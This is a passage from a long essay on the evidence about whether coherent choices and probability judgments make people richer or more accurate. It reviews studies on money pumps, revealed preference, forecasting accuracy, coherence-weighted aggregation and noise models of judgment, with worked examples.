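Gigerenzer and his colleagues can say these results show that incoherence does little lasting damage, because people correct it soon after it starts to cost them money. Defenders of coherence can reply that it did cost them money, and that they responded by becoming more coherent. I think both are right, and that the important question is how often people can see in everyday life that incoherence harms them, as clearly as they can when they lose money to the trader.

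Experiments without a trader suggest that people learn less reliably when the loss is harder to see. In a 1996 study by Cox and Grether, reversals became much rarer over five rounds of an auction. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds with real money. In a 2009 study, market experience removed the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common. Someone who chooses a worse insurance policy every year because of how the insurer presents it may never notice the loss.

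### When inconsistent people earn more

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, report an experiment in which incoherent people earned more than coherent people. They gave 881 people in Canada 40 choices between an earlier payment and a later one, and 32 choices between gambles. They counted a person as time-inconsistent if the extra money she wanted for waiting depended on when the wait began. For example, she might prefer $100 today to $110 in a month, but prefer $110 in seven months to $100 in six.

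Berg and colleagues found that time-inconsistent people had higher expected payoffs than consistent people, as did people whose choices between gambles broke the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. Some participants answered the same 72 questions again six months later, and those who gave exactly the same answers earned less on average than those who changed some. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for how much risk people took and for their social and economic circumstances.

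Berg and colleagues explain that most of the consistent people were consistently impatient or consistently cautious, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of consistency itself. Suppose everyone makes ten choices between $100 now and $110 later. Of ten consistent people, eight always take the money now and get $1,000, while two always wait and get $1,100, for an average of $1,020. An inconsistent person who waits half the time gets $1,050, more than that average but less than the two who always wait. The payoff in this example depends only on how often a person waits. Among people who wait equally often, consistency makes no difference, because nobody in the experiment tries to exploit the inconsistent ones.

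Time-inconsistent people also earned more on the gambles, where nobody had to wait, which is harder to explain in this way. Perhaps some participants gave the same kind of answer throughout without thinking much, which would have made them look consistent and earn less on both sets of questions. That is only a guess, and the result deserves a follow-up.

Choices between dated payments may also be a poor test of time-consistency, since people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided this problem by asking people when they wanted to do unpleasant work, and found considerably more inconsistency in these choices than in choices about money.

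It is also debatable whether changing one's mind should count as incoherence. Berg and colleagues discuss American men who pay $5,000 to $15,000 to reverse a vasectomy. A man who never changed his mind would have saved that money. But a man who now wants children would hardly be better off sticking to his old preference just to be consistent.

### Measuring consistency in budgets

Economists have a test of coherence that applies to ordinary shopping. Suppose Iris spends $10 a week on apples and bread. In the first week, a bag of apples and a loaf cost $1 each, and she buys eight bags and two loaves. In the second week, apples cost 50 cents a bag and bread costs $1.50 a loaf, and she buys two bags and six loaves.

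In the first week, she could have bought the second week's basket for $8, but she chose the one with more apples, so she seems to prefer it. In the second week, she could have bought the basket with more apples for $7, but she chose the one with more bread. If she always prefers more food to less, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both choices.

A set of choices has *revealed-preference consistency* if a single utility function, which gives each basket of goods a score, could explain them all. The test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if a person's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she prefers basket A to basket B, she must never choose B when A is cheaper. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices passes this test exactly when it can be explained by some utility function in which having more raises the score.

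Almost everyone fails such a strict test if they make enough choices, so researchers also measure how badly a person fails. Afriat's *efficiency index* does this by shrinking all her budgets by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. For a number e between 0 and 1, the researcher counts basket i as preferred to basket j only if

e × (cost of basket i when she chose it) ≥ cost of basket j at the same prices

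The index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains or, if there is no highest value, the limit of such values from below. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. Iris scores 0.8 because with a budget of just under $8 she could not have bought the second basket in the first week, so her first choice would not show which basket she prefers.

### Consistency and wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) found in *Who Is (More) Rational?* that people who made more consistent choices were richer. A consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth.

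In the experiment, described in the 2013 version of the paper, Choi and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices each. In each choice, a participant divided points between two accounts, each equally likely to be the one that counted. The rate at which she could trade points in one account for points in the other varied from choice to choice. At the end, the computer picked one choice at random and paid the participant for it, up to €25. The average efficiency index was 0.88. Participants who were younger, had higher incomes or had more education tended to score higher.

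The main analysis of wealth covered 517 households and used the score of the person who handled each household's finances. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations, ages and family structures, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth. That is about €17,000 for a household with €93,000, the median in the wider group with wealth data. Controlling for earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan barely changed the estimate.

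Dividing points inconsistently in an experiment did not itself cost anyone €17,000, so the score must be a sign of something else about how people handle money. Choi and colleagues think it reflects a general ability to make good decisions. As evidence, they report that people with higher scores were more likely to own their homes, and Dutch tax rules strongly favoured home ownership. But wealth also makes it easier to buy a home, so this is weak evidence about what made these people wealthy.

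Intelligence could explain much of the link between consistency and wealth. People who are good with numbers may make more consistent choices in an experiment and also manage their money better, even if consistency does nothing for them. Choi and colleagues had only one usable test of cognitive ability, which consisted of three trick questions, and many participants hadn't taken it. Each extra correct answer went with about 12% more wealth, and controlling for scores on the test weakened the link somewhat. A longer test taken by everyone might weaken it further.

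A high score doesn't always show good judgment, either. Someone who puts every point into the same account all 25 times gets a perfect 1, even though both accounts are equally likely to pay and she often buys the more expensive points. Choi and colleagues calculated another score that also penalizes such choices, but it didn't help them predict wealth once they had taken the original score into account.

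They also compared the efficiency index with a measure of consistency from another experiment, which 624 of the same people had taken part in. The two measures predicted wealth about equally well, but the correlation between them was only 0.18. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) examines whether people who are consistent in one setting are also consistent in another. If they mostly aren't, a score from one experiment may be a poor guide to the many different decisions that affect a household's wealth.

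### How much a trader could take from shoppers

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, tried to put a price on the incoherence in real shopping. A trader who knew what Iris would buy could buy the basket with more apples at the second week's prices, for $7, and sell it to her at the first week's prices, for $10. He could also buy the other basket at the first week's prices, for $8, and sell it to her at the second week's prices, for $10. His profit would be $5, or 25% of the $20 she spends. Echenique and colleagues call this percentage the *money pump index*.

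"The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations" measures an inconsistency by the share of spending that someone could extract from a household by exploiting it. The paper applies this index to food purchases by 494 households at four American supermarkets from 1991 to 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods to reduce the effect of stocking up. It found that 396 of the households made inconsistent choices at some point. The index for a typical inconsistency was about 6%, or $12.80 of the average $213 that households spent on food each month.

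A trader could take much less than 6% of a household's total food budget, because the index covers only the periods in which the household's choices conflict. The 26 periods form 325 pairs, and the median household's choices conflicted in two of them. A perfect trader who took 6% of the spending in both periods of each conflicting pair would make roughly $50 out of a food budget of more than $5,000. No real trader could do this, because he could not buy food at another month's prices.

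The households may not have been incoherent. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some shoppers had coupons. When they allowed for price errors as large as the coupon discounts, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that every household was fully consistent. Their test is weak because it is designed in a way that rejects too rarely, but they could reject consistency in about 5% of cases only after assuming errors a fifth as large.

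A simulation raises another doubt about what the inconsistencies mean. When Echenique and colleagues replaced the real purchases with random ones, only three or four of the 494 households failed the test, far fewer than with the real purchases. It would be strange to conclude that the households shopped worse than they would have by choosing at random. Their tastes or needs may have changed from month to month, for example when they had guests, although the researchers found no seasonal pattern.

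Despite these problems, the results agree with the Dutch experiment that poorer, older and less educated households had more severe inconsistencies, even though one study measured grocery purchases and the other measured choices in an online experiment. The amount a trader could take also depends on which kind of incoherence he exploits. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of money pump, each corresponding to a different version of utility maximization.

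### Decision competence and life outcomes

Psychologists have studied the question with tests that combine several decision-making skills. Parker and Fischhoff (2005) gave seven tasks to young people in a long-running study. Scores on the tasks had small positive correlations with one another. Participants with lower total scores took more harmful risks, even after the researchers controlled for two measures of cognitive ability. Arkes and colleagues set this study aside because it didn't connect particular violations of coherence with worse results in the same area of life.

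In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) developed an adult version of the decision-making competence test. They compared people's scores with their answers to a questionnaire about bad outcomes that poor decisions can cause. According to *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, these include serious ones such as bankruptcy. People who did better on the test reported better outcomes, and UBC Sauder's online summary of the test, *Adult Decision Making Competence*, gives the correlation as 0.29. Scores therefore account for about 8% of the variation in reported outcomes.

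This link is modest, and it is weaker evidence about coherence than it may seem. One of the tasks, in which people apply a given rule for choosing among products, mainly tests careful reading and reasoning. People also reported their own outcomes, and some may have forgotten or hidden the worst ones. Scores rose with cognitive ability and social status, both of which can protect people from bankruptcy in other ways. In *Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) return to whether such tests measure more than intelligence.

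### What would settle the question

Comparing coherent people with incoherent ones can't show whether incoherence costs people money, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. Researchers would need to train a randomly chosen group to be more coherent and see whether its members lose less money than people who weren't trained. Such training may be possible, since courses have improved high-school students' scores on decision-making tests.

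Such an experiment could recruit several thousand adults and give them all a full test of cognitive ability. Half would learn to find and fix contradictions in their own financial choices. The rest would spend the same amount of time on arithmetic and facts about money, so that better numeracy alone wouldn't explain any difference between the groups. With the participants' permission, researchers could then use bank and insurance records to track fees, interest and overpriced policies for several years. Records are better than questionnaires for this, and they can reveal mistakes that people never notice. Choi and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Agarwal and others that used such data to identify credit-card users whose choices were clearly worse than the alternatives.

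The researchers would first have to check that the training made people more coherent outside the classroom. If it did and their losses fell by more than the other group's, incoherence had been costing them money. If they became more coherent but lost just as much, the link between consistency and wealth in the Dutch data would probably be due to ability or something else that affects both.

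## Are coherent judges more accurate?

Incoherence may also make people less accurate, even if nobody ever takes money from them. Researchers have to measure coherence and accuracy in the same people to find out whether coherent people are more accurate than incoherent ones, because the guaranteed gain from correcting Clara's forecast doesn't show this.

In several studies from 1987 to 1994, George Wright and his colleagues tested whether coherence correlated with accuracy among people with different levels of expertise. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reports that these studies found no consistent correlation. In *Coherence, Calibration, and Expertise in Judgmental Probability Forecasting*, Wright, Rowe and colleagues (1994) concluded that people's coherence might not predict their accuracy.

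Collins and colleagues think this conclusion was premature, partly because the studies were too small. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2.

They also object to the scoring. Suppose a forecaster gives an event and its opposite 60% each on one question, and 40% each on the next. Her probabilities add up to 120% and then 80%. Wright's coherence score averaged such errors with their signs, so the extra 20 points and the missing 20 points would cancel, and she would look perfectly coherent. The accuracy score squared the errors, so they couldn't cancel. These objections are good reasons to think Wright's studies could have missed a link between coherence and accuracy, but they don't show that there was one.

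### Economists and prostate cancer

The economists whom Arkes and colleagues mention took part in a later study, *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016). An interviewer at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association approached men who looked at least 40. The 133 men who answered questions, 123 of them economists, each received $3 or a Swiss chocolate bar.

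The interviewer first asked the men to estimate the chance that an American man will be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime, and the chance that he will die of it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%, and the men's average guesses were 27% and 6%. Each man's accuracy score came from these two answers.

The next questions were about men in their fifties who have no symptoms and take the PSA blood test for the first time. The interviewer said that 5% of them test positive and 2.5% have prostate cancer. Each respondent then estimated the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer, P(C|+), and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive, P(+|C). By Bayes' rule, the first must be half the second:

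P(C|+) / P(+|C) = P(C) / P(+) = 2.5% / 5% = 1/2

A man who answered 30% and 60% was therefore coherent, and so was one who answered 5% and 10%, although the published figures were 34% and 68%. Berg and colleagues scored both qualities on a logarithmic scale:

Inconsistency = | ln(P(C|+) / P(+|C)) − ln(1/2) |

Inaccuracy = average of | ln(guess / published figure) | over the two lifetime risks

On this scale, a guess of twice the published figure has the same error, 0.69, as a guess of half that figure.

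Among the 125 men with both scores, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.04. The 24 men who got the ratio exactly right had an average inaccuracy of 1.26, compared with 0.90 for the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if coherent people were more accurate. The two least accurate men in the sample were both perfectly coherent. Inconsistency also didn't predict whether a man had taken the PSA test himself.

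The sample was large enough to rule out a strong link between these two scores. Berg and colleagues calculate that they had a 96.7% chance of detecting a true correlation of one third. But if the true correlation was 0.2, their chance of detecting it was only about 61%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.22 to 0.13, so a weak link remains possible.

It's less clear what we can conclude from the result about coherence in general. An economist can give coherent answers by making one number half of another, without knowing anything about prostate cancer, and a man who has read up on the disease may not remember Bayes' rule. Berg and colleagues deliberately used separate questions to score coherence and accuracy, so that neither score would affect the other by construction. The study is therefore a fair test of whether men who are coherent about one thing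 are better informed about another, but it doesn't test whether incoherent beliefs are themselves less accurate.

The same data contain some evidence on that second question. Berg and colleagues singled out 45 men for gross errors in reasoning. The most common error, which 36 of the 133 respondents made, was to say that a man who tests positive is more than 50% likely to have cancer. By the interviewer's numbers, 5% of the men test positive and 2.5% have cancer, so at most half of those who test positive can have it. Averaged on the logarithmic scale, the 45 men's estimates of this chance came to about 66% and the others' to about 30%. The published figure was 34%.

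Some of this gap arises because an answer above 50% was one way to qualify for the group. But a man who had checked his answer against the numbers he had just heard would have avoided a large error. On the lifetime risks, which those numbers don't constrain, the 45 men were if anything more accurate than the others. When Berg and colleagues scored accuracy on all five beliefs, they still found no positive correlation between accuracy and inconsistency.

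### Elite forecasters

Researchers can also start with people who are known to be accurate and test their coherence. In the early 2010s, an American intelligence research agency sponsored tournaments in which thousands of people forecast political events, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. The organisers called the most accurate 2% each year "superforecasters". In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave reasoning problems to superforecasters, to less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments and to undergraduates. They ran two surveys, with 340 and 343 participants, and some forecasters took both.

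The second survey contained five problems that require Bayes' rule. One of them, about mammograms, works like the earlier medical test with a 1% base rate. The table shows the share of each group that came within one percentage point of the right answer.

| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
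| HIV test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Cracked engine part | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Cookie from one of two jars | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Ball from one of two urns | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |

Superforecasters did best on all five problems, but those who got a problem wrong were usually as far off as anyone else who got it wrong. Their advantage therefore came mainly from more of them knowing Bayes' rule or thinking to use it.

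The results of the first survey were less clear. In one problem, a doctor thinks a patient has an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of one of two others. A scan would tell the two others apart, but it is equally likely to come out positive or negative if the patient has the first. Whatever the result, the first disease remains the most likely, so the scan can't change the treatment. Among superforecasters, 71% saw that the scan was pointless, compared with 63% of other forecasters (a gap that could be due to chance) and 38% of undergraduates. In a problem about which evidence to collect, 41% of superforecasters chose a useful pair of facts, compared with 36% of other forecasters and 32% of undergraduates. These differences could also be due to chance. Superforecasters tied with or beat the other groups on every task.

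Mellers and colleagues conclude that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had supposed. But the superforecasters differed from the other groups in many ways. They had worked in teams that shared information and reviewed their mistakes, while the other forecasters had worked alone and received no training in probability. About two thirds of the superforecasters had postgraduate degrees, and as a group they scored higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster. The undergraduates were nearly 20 years younger than the forecasters and had no experience of forecasting. The study therefore shows that a group of very accurate people was also good at probability problems, but not how closely coherence and accuracy go together among people with similar backgrounds.

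The problems also supplied all the numbers, so they tested whether people could reach the experimenter's solution, which Dunwoody would call interpersonal coherence. A superforecaster might solve every problem and still give incoherent forecasts about an election.

### A questionnaire for coherence

Studies that score each person on both coherence and accuracy address the question more directly. In 2012, Weaver and Stewart measured coherence, accuracy and intelligence in college students. Collins and colleagues cite this study as evidence that coherence and accuracy are correlated. Mellers and colleagues list it among studies that found only a weak connection, which is compatible with a correlation.

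The strongest evidence for a link comes from the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a test designed for forecasters. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) describes it as a questionnaire on how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. It covers the complement rule and monotonicity. Monotonicity means, for example, that a forecaster can't give a war a lower probability of ending by December than by June, because a war that has ended by June has also ended by December.

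Ho and colleagues used the scale in three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, one of them on a public website. People who scored higher on the scale made more accurate forecasts in all three. Their scores also accounted for differences in accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure the researchers collected.

In an earlier poster, Ho and Budescu (2020) reported a correlation of −0.41 between coherence and the accuracy score among 243 users of the website Good Judgment Open. The sign is negative because a lower score means smaller errors. Coherence therefore accounted for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. It predicted accuracy better than tests of numeracy or cognitive reflection (whether people stop to check a tempting answer). When people took a version of the coherence scale again a week later, their two scores correlated at between 0.66 and 0.76, so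 the scale measures something fairly stable.

These forecasters chose to make predictions in their free time, and 83% of them were men. Their average score on the scale was 0.88, so most were already quite coherent. It would be useful to know whether the link is as strong among people who rarely think about probabilities.

### Weighting a crowd by coherence

If coherent people tend to be more accurate, giving their forecasts more weight should improve a group forecast. The usual way to combine forecasts is to average them with equal weights. Researchers can also give more weight to people who have been accurate in the past, but this requires a record of their accuracy. Weighting by coherence requires only two or more logically related answers from each person.

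In this method, a researcher first *coherentizes* each person's answers by replacing them with the nearest coherent set. She then gives less weight to people whose original answers were further from the corrected ones, and averages the corrected answers using these weights.

Suppose Jack and Kate judge three statements used in one of these experiments: that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one or the other. Only one man can have been first, so the first two probabilities must add up to the third. Jack's answers of 80%, 10% and 90% are coherent. Kate's are 40%, 50% and 60%, so her first two add up to 90%, 30 points more than her third. The nearest coherent answers are 30%, 40% and 70%. Each differs from hers by 10 points, so the distance between the two sets is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17.

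One common formula for the weights is:

Weight = e^(−β × distance)

The researcher chooses β, which sets how heavily incoherence counts against a person. If β is 0, everyone counts equally. If β is 10, Jack's weight is 1 and Kate's is about 0.18. The group's probability for Armstrong is then (1 × 80% + 0.18 × 30%) / 1.18, or about 72%.

| | Armstrong | Aldrin | One or the other | Average error (points) |
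|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 80% | 10% | 90% | 13 |
| Kate | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50 |
| Kate, coherentized | 30% | 40% | 70% | 47 |
| Plain average | 60% | 30% | 75% | 32 |
| Average after coherentizing | 55% | 25% | 80% | 30 |
| Weighted average after coherentizing | 72% | 15% | 87% | 18 |

Coherentizing helps a little, and weighting helps much more, because the coherent judge also knows more about the moon landing. If Jack had been just as confident about Aldrin and answered 10%, 80% and 90%, he would have been equally coherent, but weighting would have lowered the group's probability for Armstrong from 20% to 13%. Coherentizing is mathematically guaranteed to improve the set of answers as a whole, while weighting works only if coherent people tend to be right.

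### How well weighting works

Collins and colleagues credit Predd and others with showing in 2008 that coherence weighting improves group forecasts about sports and the economy. Researchers have since used it to forecast American presidential elections. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) report improvements of up to 30% over a plain average from coherentizing and weighting combined.

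Coherentizing judgments improves accuracy more reliably than giving more weight to coherent people. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) tested both steps on forecasts and on events with known probabilities, and found that coherentizing always improved accuracy. More coherent people were also more accurate, but the benefit of weighting varied with how the researchers asked for probabilities and calculated the weights.

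Collins and colleagues reanalysed two sets of data to find out when weighting works best. The first came from the 2013 study and included the question about the moon landing. In that study, 58 psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. One group saw each topic's four statements together, while the other saw one statement from every topic in each round. Collins and colleagues drew simulated groups of up to 100 judges from these students. They coherentized everyone's answers before comparing weighted with unweighted averages, so any further gain came from the weights.

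Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. It helped more when the related statements were far apart, probably because it is hard to stay coherent over such a gap without knowing the answers. Most of the benefit came with the first ten or so judges.

The second set of data came from 2,858 people who answered questions about two species of turtle on an imaginary island. They received some of the relevant probabilities and had to work out the rest. Here weighting reduced the average error by up to 38%, but this larger reduction is weaker evidence about knowledge of the world. Anyone who applied Bayes' rule correctly to the supplied numbers would get the right answers, so measuring coherence on such a task is close to measuring accuracy.

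Both percentages are also best cases. Collins and colleagues tried three weighting formulas, each at three strengths, in groups of many sizes, and a forecaster who had to choose one combination in advance should expect less. Each condition of the first experiment had only about 30 students, so the simulated groups of 100 included the same students several times.

With very heavy weighting (β = 100), some groups of 100 judging the turtles were slightly less accurate than groups of 25, though still more accurate than an unweighted average. The cause was four people who had answered 50% to every question. Their answers happened to count as coherent, and larger groups were more likely to include one of them. On the general-knowledge questions, heavy weighting reduced the average error but made a given group slightly less likely to beat the unweighted average, because it occasionally gave a lot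 of weight to someone who was coherent, certain and wrong.

People often say 50% when they have no idea. Someone who gives 50% to both an event and its opposite passes a test that checks only whether the two add up to 100%. A test with three related statements is better at detecting such answers. A student who gives 50% to Armstrong, 50% to Aldrin and 50% to one or the other is incoherent, because the third answer should equal the sum of the first two, which is 100%. Karvetski's team got better results when they left out the test with opposites and relied on the one with three statements.

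Coherence on one question was a weaker guide to accuracy on others. When Collins and colleagues weighted each student's answers on a topic by her coherence on the other 59, accuracy improved only slightly for the group that saw related statements far apart, and hardly at all for the group that saw them together. On the turtle task, coherence on one kind of probability helped predict accuracy on another, but was much less useful than coherence on the answers being assessed. Fan and colleagues also found that weighting helped more on the questions used to calculate the weights than on unrelated ones.

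Even when weighting forecasts by coherence helps, simpler methods may do better. In *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation* (2021), Ho compared many ways of combining forecasts in two samples. Among methods that used test scores to decide whom to trust, keeping only the most coherent forecasters worked best. But the most accurate method overall was a statistical one that used no information about individuals, although methods of that kind varied more in accuracy.

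### How far the results conflict

The results conflict if they are treated as estimates of the same correlation. When both are expressed in the same direction, Ho and Budescu's figure is 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.51, while the interval for the economists has an upper limit of 0.13. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

But the two studies measured different things. Ho and Budescu compared scores on a questionnaire about several rules of probability with accuracy in forecasting, which also requires people to put probabilities on events. The economists' scores came from one pair of answers for coherence and one pair for accuracy, on largely unrelated questions. Scores based on so few answers are noisy, which makes correlations look weaker. If the true correlation were 0.5, and only 30% of the variation in each score reflected lasting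 differences between people, a researcher would expect to observe a correlation of 0.15.

The economists' result seems less surprising given the general-knowledge experiment, where coherence on other topics was also a poor guide to accuracy. Together, the results suggest that incoherence is most informative about the beliefs that clash. If Kate's answers about the moon landing don't fit together, we have good reason to doubt those answers, but only weak reason to doubt what she says about geography.

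The connection between coherence and accuracy also depends on the field. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that experts often give poor probabilities in fields where they have little background data or feedback. In such a field, the most coherent experts may know no more than their colleagues, in which case researchers would find little connection between coherence and accuracy.

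When coherence and accuracy are correlated, general ability probably explains part of the link. Mellers and colleagues report that, in Weaver and Stewart's study, intelligence had an average correlation of 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. If intelligence alone connected the two, their correlation would be about 0.17 × 0.28, or 0.05. That is far below 0.41, though the numbers come from different people and tests.

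Education, effort and practice could account for more of the link. Someone who answers a questionnaire about probability carefully is probably careful with her forecasts too. An organisation that only wants to know whose forecasts to trust can use the scale whatever the reason for the link. But the reason matters to a forecaster who is thinking of studying probability to become more accurate, because none of these correlations shows that becoming more coherent would make her better informed.

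## Why coherence and accuracy go together, and when they do not

Studying probability would make a forecaster more accurate only if her errors come from breaking its rules. Collins and colleagues think this is true of some tasks, and they call the connection between coherence and accuracy in those tasks *causal*. The turtle questions are an example, since people could have avoided their errors by applying Bayes' rule.

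In other tasks the connection is *diagnostic*, meaning coherence is only a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon gives 100% to Armstrong, 0% to Buzz Aldrin and 100% to one or the other. Her answers add up even if she has never heard of additivity. Kate, whose answers didn't add up, could fix them by learning additivity, but she still wouldn't know who was first.

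Many tasks require both factual knowledge and coherent reasoning. Someone who is sure that Armstrong was the first person on the moon can deduce that Aldrin wasn't, without knowing anything else about Aldrin. A political forecaster needs facts about a country and also has to combine them properly.

If forecasters' errors come from broken rules, Collins and colleagues recommend making the logical links between questions easy to see. If the aim is to find out which forecasters know the subject, they recommend placing related questions far apart, so that those who are guessing contradict themselves. They also suggest asking the same question more than once, which would expose forecasters who guess afresh each time, but not those who always say 50% or are confidently wrong.

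### What a coherence check can detect

Suppose Laura estimates the chance that a bill will pass and, some time later, the chance that it will fail. She wrongly believes that an influential senator supports it, which raises her estimate of its chances. Her answers also vary a little at random. If t is the right probability given the available evidence, d is the effect of her mistaken belief, and e₁ and e₂ are the random errors, she reports:

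Chance of passing = t + d + e₁

Chance of failing = 1 − t − d + e₂

The two reports add up to 1 + e₁ + e₂. The error in her belief, d, cancels out because it raises one report by exactly as much as it lowers the other. Checking the sum can therefore reveal noise but not d.

Let d be 0.2, and let the random errors be independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The mean squared error of each report, measured from the right probability, is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Coherentizing subtracts half of any excess in the reports' sum over 100% from each report, so the error in her reported chance of passing changes from d + e₁ to d + (e₁ − e₂)/2. This halves the noise's contribution to the mean squared error from 0.01 to 0.005, and the total falls to 0.045. The 0.04 from d remains, and only evidence about the senator could remove it.

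| | Mistaken belief (d) | Noise (standard deviation) | Typical gap between sum and 100% | Mean squared error | After coherentizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 0.2 | 0.1 | 14 points | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Martin | 0 | 0.2 | 28 points | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Nina | 0.2 | 0 | 0 points | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Martin and Nina are equally accurate at first, although he is very incoherent and she is perfectly coherent. Coherence will predict accuracy well among people who differ mostly in how noisy their judgments are, but badly among people who differ mostly in their false beliefs.

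The check misses a mistaken belief only if the person applies that belief consistently. If Laura thought of the senator when estimating the chance of passing but forgot him when estimating the chance of failing, her two estimates would add up to about 120%.

### Noise in memory

Some psychologists think noise explains much of the incoherence that experimenters find. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that a person judges how likely frost is by going through the days she remembers and counting the frosty ones. She has a small chance r of misreading each day, taking a frosty one for a frost-free one or the reverse. If P is the true share of frosty days in her memory, then:

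Average estimate = (1 − 2r) × P + r

Suppose r is 10% and 10 of every 100 remembered days were frosty. On average she counts nine of those ten, plus nine of the other 90 by mistake, so she estimates 18%. Her average estimate for no frost is 82% instead of 90%. The misreadings are random, but they push both average estimates towards 50%. Because the two still add up to 100%, the check on complements misses the 8-point error in each, just as it would miss a mistaken belief.

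Other checks do detect it. If she divides an event into four mutually exclusive parts and estimates each separately, those estimates will on average add up to 30 points more than her estimate for the whole. She will also sometimes commit the conjunction fallacy. If frost nearly always comes with cold, her average estimates for "frosty" and "frosty and cold" will be almost equal, and random variation can easily make her estimate for "frosty and cold" the higher of the two.

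The theory predicts which rules people will satisfy on average. Under the axioms, each of these sums is exactly 0:

| Sum | Predicted average |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | r |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 2r |

Each added estimate contributes an extra r and each subtracted estimate removes one, so the noise cancels when there are equal numbers of both.

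Costello and Watts tested the top sum on data from 83 people who estimated the chances of 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, yet the sum averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. The cancellation happened only on average, since individual sums had a standard deviation of 27 points.

In a second experiment, with 66 students, the two sums that should average 0 averaged −3.9 and 3.8. Costello and Watts pooled them and reported an average of almost exactly zero, but this is because the two deviations cancel. Each average was more than three standard errors from zero if the 594 values behind it are treated as independent. In later work, Costello and Watts assumed more noise for "and" and "or" questions, which allows such deviations.

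The other sums also behaved as predicted, with those predicted to equal 2r averaging about twice those predicted to equal r. This adds little evidence because all the sums use the same answers, and if the top two average 0, the rest of the pattern follows by arithmetic.

A crude heuristic can pass the same tests. Suppose someone gives rain a 40% chance and wind a 60% chance. For "rain and wind" she takes an average that puts 70% of the weight on the lower number, and gets 46%. For "rain or wind" she puts 70% of the weight on the higher number, and gets 54%. Her answers satisfy the top sum exactly, since 40 + 60 = 46 + 54, even though she has rated "rain and wind" as likelier than rain, which is impossible. The experiments therefore show that people's errors cancel, but they don't show that people follow probability theory apart from random noise.

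Costello and Watts also estimated r for each student and found that students with higher values committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of this correlation is built in, because overestimating "A and B" raises both a student's estimated r and the number of fallacies they commit.

### Small mental samples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, argue that similar errors can come from a sensible way of dealing with too little information. They suppose that a person remembers or imagines a small number of cases. If she thinks of eight June mornings and none was frosty, it would be rash to conclude that frost in June is impossible. She therefore moves her estimate towards 50%:

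Estimate = (cases with the event + β) / (all cases + 2β)

Here β reflects how common she expects middling probabilities to be. If β is 1, she estimates 1/10 instead of 0. Her average estimates then equal those of someone who misreads 10% of her memories, so they break the same rules.

The adjustment gives up coherence to gain accuracy. With eight cases, β equal to 1 and true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it cuts the mean squared error from about 0.021 to 0.017. But for an event with a true probability of 10%, it raises the error from about 0.011 to 0.014. She could improve the adjusted estimates further by making them coherent, as the accuracy argument guarantees.

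The two theories make different predictions about conditional probabilities. Suppose 10% of days are frosty, 10% are icy, and 80% of frosty days are icy. When someone who misreads 10% of her memories recalls frosty days, she will wrongly include many frost-free days, few of which were icy. On average, she will put the chance of ice given frost at about 43%. Someone who imagines eight frosty days and adjusts the result will say 74% on average. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that their theory, in which people imagine cases and adjust, matched people's average answers better. Which theory better matched the spread of individual answers depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people imagine.

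### Why some people are both more coherent and more accurate

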